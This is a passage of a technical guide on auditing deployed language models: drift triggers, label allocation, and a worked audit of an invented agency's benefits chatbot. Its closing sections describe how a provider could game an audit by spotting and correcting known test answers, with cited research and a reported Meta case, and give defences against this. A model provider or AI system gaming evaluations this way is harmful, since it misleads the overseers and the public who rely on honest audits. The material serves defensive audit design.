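If a batch of 2,000 labels costs \$4,000, drift adds one squared percentage point a week, and each squared point costs \$500 a week in bad decisions, the company should evaluate every four weeks. The formula requires batches large enough that sampling error is small compared with the drift between batches. The cost of bad decisions is usually a guess, but the interval depends on its square root, so a guess four times too high only halves the interval.

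For the interview agent, Zhang and Esposito didn't know the costs, so they calculated how long an evaluation stays informative. After about five weeks, the uncertainty was as large as the biggest change they had seen around a software release. The range for that figure is wide, 1 to 21 weeks, because 14 batches are too few to estimate the rate of drift precisely. The agent's overall score also moved in a few steps, and the largest, in late May, did not coincide with any logged release. A company should therefore evaluate after every release and also on a regular schedule, to catch changes that nobody recorded.

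### Triggers between scheduled renewals

The mix of requests is the easiest thing to monitor, because it needs no grades. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Microsoft uses where its staff can't read customers' requests. The system labels each request on 21 attributes. A language model assigns 17 of the labels, such as intent, and ordinary software measures the other four, such as length. Only the labels leave the protected environment. The system compares their frequencies with those in the evaluation set and produces a score from 0 (no better than a random reshuffling) to 1 (identical).

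An old hand-made test set for creating Excel files scored 0.28, while a synthetic set built to match the traffic scored 0.92. The product's average accuracy rating was 4.29 out of 5 on the old set and 3.71 on the synthetic one. Levit and colleagues conclude that the old set inflated the results. That is plausible, but the synthetic requests may also have been harder than real ones in ways the 21 attributes don't capture.

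They call a score below one third bad, but that threshold has no established link to the failure rate. An evaluator who has declared a shift set can use a better trigger and renew the evaluation set when the current mix of requests falls outside the shift set, because the computed worst case no longer applies. Growth in requests that fit no stratum should also trigger renewal.

The comparison should be with the mix the audit was based on. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), which studies loan predictions, typically compares each year with the previous three. A moving reference like this can miss slow change. The share of writing in ChatGPT requests fell by about half a point a month, so an alarm triggered by a two-point change from one month to the next might have missed the whole decline.

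Failure rates need their own trigger, because they can rise while the mix stays the same. In an experiment on changes in AI judges, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found that repeating an ordinary significance test after every new label raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. Betting scores like those used in adaptive audits avoid this problem. With a tolerated failure rate of 10%, a well-tuned bet needs about 70 random labels to detect a jump to 20%, but about 650 to detect a rise to 13%. At 200 labels a week, detecting the smaller rise would take more than three weeks.

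Li also found that a monitor for the pooled average never detected a mild drop in quality confined to one topic, whereas separate monitors for each topic did. Separate monitors need stricter thresholds because each adds a chance of a false alarm.

When an alarm goes off, the evaluator should first regrade the anchors. If the grades have changed, the judge has changed. Otherwise, the evaluator should rerun the fixed prompts. If the results are worse than before, the cause is probably the model or the software around it. The recent part may then still represent current requests well, but the evaluator needs to regenerate and regrade its outputs. If the fixed prompts give the same results as before but new traffic fails more often, the inputs have probably changed, and the evaluator should replace the recent part immediately.

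## A worked audit: assembling the set and stating what it shows

Suppose a public agency plans to have a language model answer people's questions about benefits. The agency and all its data are invented, but a real audit would involve the same decisions and calculations.

The agency's contract with the developer allows the model to fail on at most 8% of questions. An answer fails if a trained caseworker judges that it would lead the person asking to do the wrong thing. Staff divided the 50,000 questions logged in a three-month pilot into four strata: urgent, second-language, eligibility and routine. Some questions fit more than one stratum, such as an urgent question from someone writing in a second language, so staff put each question in the first stratum on that list that applied.

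Managers think two things could change the mix. An outreach campaign would bring in more people who write in a second language, and a change in the benefit rules would lead to more eligibility questions and more urgent ones.

| Kind of question | Failure rate in pilot | Logged mix | After language outreach | After a rule change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2% | 60% | 45% | 35% |
| Eligibility | 8% | 25% | 20% | 45% |
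| Second-language | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Urgent | 20% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Overall failure rate | | 5.2% | 6.5% | 7.3% |

All three overall rates are below the limit. The worst tenth of the logged traffic, made up of all the urgent questions and half of the second-language ones, has a failure rate of 15%. But staff graded only a few hundred answers in the pilot, so these rates are rough. The agency decides to pay for 2,000 new labels.

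### Dividing the labels

The agency considers three ways to divide the labels among the strata. The first follows the logged shares. The second is the minimax allocation, which has the smallest worst-case standard error over the three mixes. The third allocates labels in proportion to each stratum's largest share in any mix. The agency is considering it because it is also worried about severe failures, such as telling someone who faces eviction that no emergency help exists, and this allocation gives the lowest bound on the rate of a failure that never appears in the sample.

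| | By logged share | Minimax | For severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine labels | 1,200 | 435 | 828 |
| Eligibility labels | 500 | 820 | 621 |
| Second-language labels | 200 | 470 | 413 |
| Urgent labels | 100 | 275 | 138 |
| Standard error, logged mix (points) | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Standard error, outreach mix (points) | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Standard error, rule-change mix (points) | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
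| Bound on an unseen severe failure, worst mix | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.22% |

Dividing the labels by logged share gives a worst standard error of 0.73 points. The minimax allocation reduces this to 0.56 and loses almost no precision if the mix stays as it was. If the true failure rate after the outreach campaign is 6.5%, the minimax allocation has about a 76% chance of producing a 95% interval entirely below 8%, compared with about 53% for allocation by logged share. At 53%, the agency would be almost as likely to turn down an acceptable model as to approve it.

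The minimax allocation does little to rule out severe failures. It assigns few labels to routine questions because their grades vary little, but these questions make up as much as 60% of traffic, and a severe failure among them could go undetected. Dividing labels by logged share does slightly worse because it assigns only 200 labels to the second-language stratum, which could grow to 30% of traffic.

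The right allocation therefore depends on what the audit is for. This contract limits the overall failure rate but not the rate of severe failures, so the agency chooses the minimax allocation. If the contract had also required severe failures to stay below 0.3% of answers, the agency could have demonstrated compliance only with the allocation for severe failures.

### Comparing the results with the limit

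To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the audit finds the same failure rates as the pilot. The 95% interval is 4.2% to 6.2% for the logged mix and 5.4% to 7.6% for the outreach mix, so the model passes under both and under any blend of the two. For the rule-change mix, the estimate is 7.3%, with an interval of 6.2% to 8.4%. That interval includes the 8% limit, so the agency can't show whether the model would stay within the limit or exceed it. If the estimate stayed at 7.3%, about 2,900 more labels in the same proportions would bring the upper end of the interval down to 8%.

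A bigger problem is that the rule-change estimate assumes the failure rate in each stratum stays the same, but a rule change makes some old answers wrong. More labels of this kind wouldn't solve that. If the failure rate on eligibility questions rose from 8% to 12%, the overall rate would be 9.1%. If the government has already published the new rules, the agency can write questions about them and grade the answers before the rules take effect. Otherwise it should approve the model only until the rules change.

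The intervals also don't account for grading mistakes. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on sampling in financial audits, calls this nonsampling risk and notes that an auditor can examine every item and still not recognise a misstatement. If the caseworkers miss one failure in ten, the upper end of the interval for the outreach mix rises from 7.6% to 8.4%, and the model no longer passes.

To look for missed failures, a second caseworker has to regrade answers that passed. About 1,824 of the 2,000 answers pass, and about 20 of those would be missed failures. A random sample of 200 passes would contain about two of them, and about one such sample in ten would contain none, so the agency should regrade several hundred. If an AI judge did the grading, the agency would also need to compare the judge's grades with people's grades on a representative sample. *Best Practice* (2026), from the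 International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators to make this comparison.

### Adding prompts chosen to make the model fail

The agency also tests 300 adversarially selected prompts. Caseworkers write 100 on subjects that people often get wrong, an automated search produces another 100, and the last 100 are pilot questions that led to complaints. The model fails on 90 of the 300, and two of those failures are severe.

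Financial auditors separate these two ways of choosing items. The FRC, which regulates auditors in the UK, treats sampling and "selecting specific items" as different ways to obtain evidence. Under an earlier US rule from the PCAOB, every item in the population should have an opportunity to be selected for a sample. The 300 prompts don't meet that condition, so the agency excludes them from every rate. Pooling them with the random sample would give a failure rate of 11.6%, which doesn't describe any deployment.

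The random sample can still show how much a weakness found by the search matters. Caseworkers notice that many of the 90 failures concern people who receive two benefits, one of which reduces the other. They describe this kind of question in writing and look for matches in the random sample. Of the 820 eligibility questions, 41 match, and the model fails on 15 of those. Questions of this kind therefore make up about 1.3% of logged traffic and 2.3% of traffic after a rule change, where they account for 0.8 of the 7.3 points. The search doesn't inflate these figures, because it used none of the random sample.

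If the developer fixed this weakness without causing others, the estimate for the rule-change mix would fall to about 6.5% and the upper end of its interval to about 7.5%. The agency would have to confirm this on new questions, because the developer could have tuned the model to the ones it had seen.

### What to record

For each question in the random sample, the agency records the probability of selection. The pilot log contains 30,000 routine questions and 2,500 urgent ones, so a routine question had a 1.45% chance of selection and an urgent one an 11% chance. To estimate the failure rate for the log, the agency divides each grade by that probability, as Liu and colleagues do for their strata. Each routine question then represents 69 logged questions and each urgent one about nine, which gives an estimated failure rate of 5.2%. Someone who had only the 2,000 grades would get a plain average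 of 8.8% and conclude that the failure rate exceeded the limit.

The file should also contain:

- the dates on which people asked the questions, the model answered them and caseworkers graded the answers, with the model version and the agency's instructions to it;
- the three mixes, the reason for each, and evidence that the agency chose them before seeing the results;
- the rule for assigning questions to strata and the reason for the allocation;
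- the graders' qualifications and instructions, and how often two graders disagreed;
- the source of each adversarially selected prompt.

The reason for the allocation is easy to leave out. When the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) inspected financial audits, it found too little evidence of the judgements behind sample sizes.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models published between 2023 and 2025. Twelve stated at least some of their assumptions, seven specified the auditors' access to the model or other resources, and none stated what would make the results obsolete.

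The agency's results no longer apply once the developer changes the model, the agency changes its instructions, the benefit rules change, or six months pass. They also no longer apply if traffic moves too far towards the rule-change mix. The agency sets its alarm at 41% eligibility questions and 9% urgent ones, with second-language questions still at 10%, because the upper end of the interval is 7.9% at that mix.

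Outside components need an entry too. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues drew up 43 requirements from 74 earlier studies in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) and asked 128 researchers and practitioners to rate them. After reading the raters' comments, they added a 44th: an audit should identify the outside services a system depends on and explain how limited access to them restricts the conclusion. For example, if the agency's assistant looks up payment rates in another department's database, the audit covers that database only as it was on the day of the test. Owotogbe and colleagues haven't yet tested whether their requirements improve real audits.

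### What to keep from the developer

A developer that recognised the audit questions could answer them more carefully without changing how it serves the public. In the rule-change mix, each corrected routine answer lowers the estimated failure rate by 0.08 points, so correcting five of the 2,000 answers would be enough to turn a fail into a pass.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, show the same weakness in audits that check whether a classifier favours one group over another. A provider that knows the 400 queries in an audit, split evenly between two groups, can hide one percentage point of excess disparity by changing two answers.

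One real but disputed example involves Meta, the owner of Facebook. According to internal documents described in a Reuters report (Carrier Management, 2025), Meta realised that Japanese regulators were judging its efforts against scams by searching its public library of advertisements, and staff identified the most common search terms. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent advertisements they found, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which also reports Meta's response that the removals reflected genuine enforcement.

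The agency should keep its reference answers secret as well as its questions. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) considers an auditor who uses labelled data to check whether a company's answers are honest. It proves that a company that knows these data can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. It also notes that manipulation is easier when the company receives advance notice and all the queries at once. The agency can therefore send its questions over several weeks through the live service, mixed with real ones.

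The agency can also hide the sample in a larger pool. Godinot and colleagues do this with cryptography that lets the auditor see only the sampled answers. A paying customer can do it more simply, because generating answers costs far less than grading them. The agency submits 10,000 logged questions, five times as many as it needs from each stratum, and waits for the answers before drawing the 2,000 it will grade. The developer would have to correct about 25 answers in the pool to change the result as much, on average, as correcting five in a known sample.

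A larger pool alone doesn't make cheating easier to detect. Suppose the agency includes 50 randomly chosen check questions for which it already has the model's ordinary answers. The developer alters 0.25% of answers whether it changes five in 2,000 or 25 in 10,000, so the chance that it alters at least one answer to a check question is about 12% either way. Godinot and colleagues found that hiding the sample often roughly doubled the chance of detection. They assumed that the provider doesn't know which sample the auditor will draw, so it changes enough extra answers to have at least an 80% chance of passing. They tested ordinary classifiers, which give the same answer every time, but a language model's answers can vary from run to run, so the agency would have to compare failure rates on many check questions.

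The standard itself shouldn't be secret. The developer needs the definitions of the strata, the grading instructions, the limit and some practice questions. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium, does this with its AILuminate safety benchmark. In each language, it has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test. MLCommons' rules, set out in *Technical Users*, allow developers to publish only official results under its name.

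The developer should also see some of the failures on the adversarially selected prompts, so that it can fix them. The agency might hand over half and keep the rest to test whether the fixes work on other questions. The developer's servers receive every question the agency runs, so the agency should draw a new random sample for the next audit.

### Wording the conclusions

Owotogbe and colleagues recommend specifying the system, the conditions and the acceptance criterion in a claim. The agency's main finding could read: "With the agency's current instructions, the tested version of the model fails on fewer than 8% of questions in the mix logged during the pilot (estimate 5.2%, 95% interval 4.2% to 6.2%)." The table lists other claims that the audit supports, next to tempting claims that it doesn't support.

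| Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|
| "If second-language questions rise to 30% of traffic as described, we estimate a failure rate of 6.5% (5.4% to 7.6%), provided the rate for each kind of question stays the same." | "The model is 95% accurate." |
| "For the mix expected after a rule change, we estimate 7.3% (6.2% to 8.4%). We can't show that the model would meet the limit, and new rules could raise the rate further." | "The model will meet the limit after the rule change, because 7.3% is below 8%." |
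| "We saw no severe failure in 2,000 randomly drawn questions. With 95% confidence, severe failures affect at most 0.41% of answers under any of the three mixes, if graders recognised them all." | "The model does not make severe errors." |
| "The model failed on 90 of 300 questions chosen to be difficult, twice severely." | "The model fails on 30% of difficult questions." |

The model made two severe errors on the adversarially selected prompts, so the agency already knows that the unsupported sentence about severe errors is false. The audit can't establish an error rate for difficult questions in general, because the 300 are not a random sample of all difficult questions.

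An accurate percentage can sound reassuring even when many people are affected. If the agency expects 200,000 questions a year, the bound of 0.41% allows for up to about 830 severely wrong answers. Managers who read only "no severe failure in 2,000 questions" would probably not guess that the audit can't rule out that many, so the agency should print the number next to the percentage.
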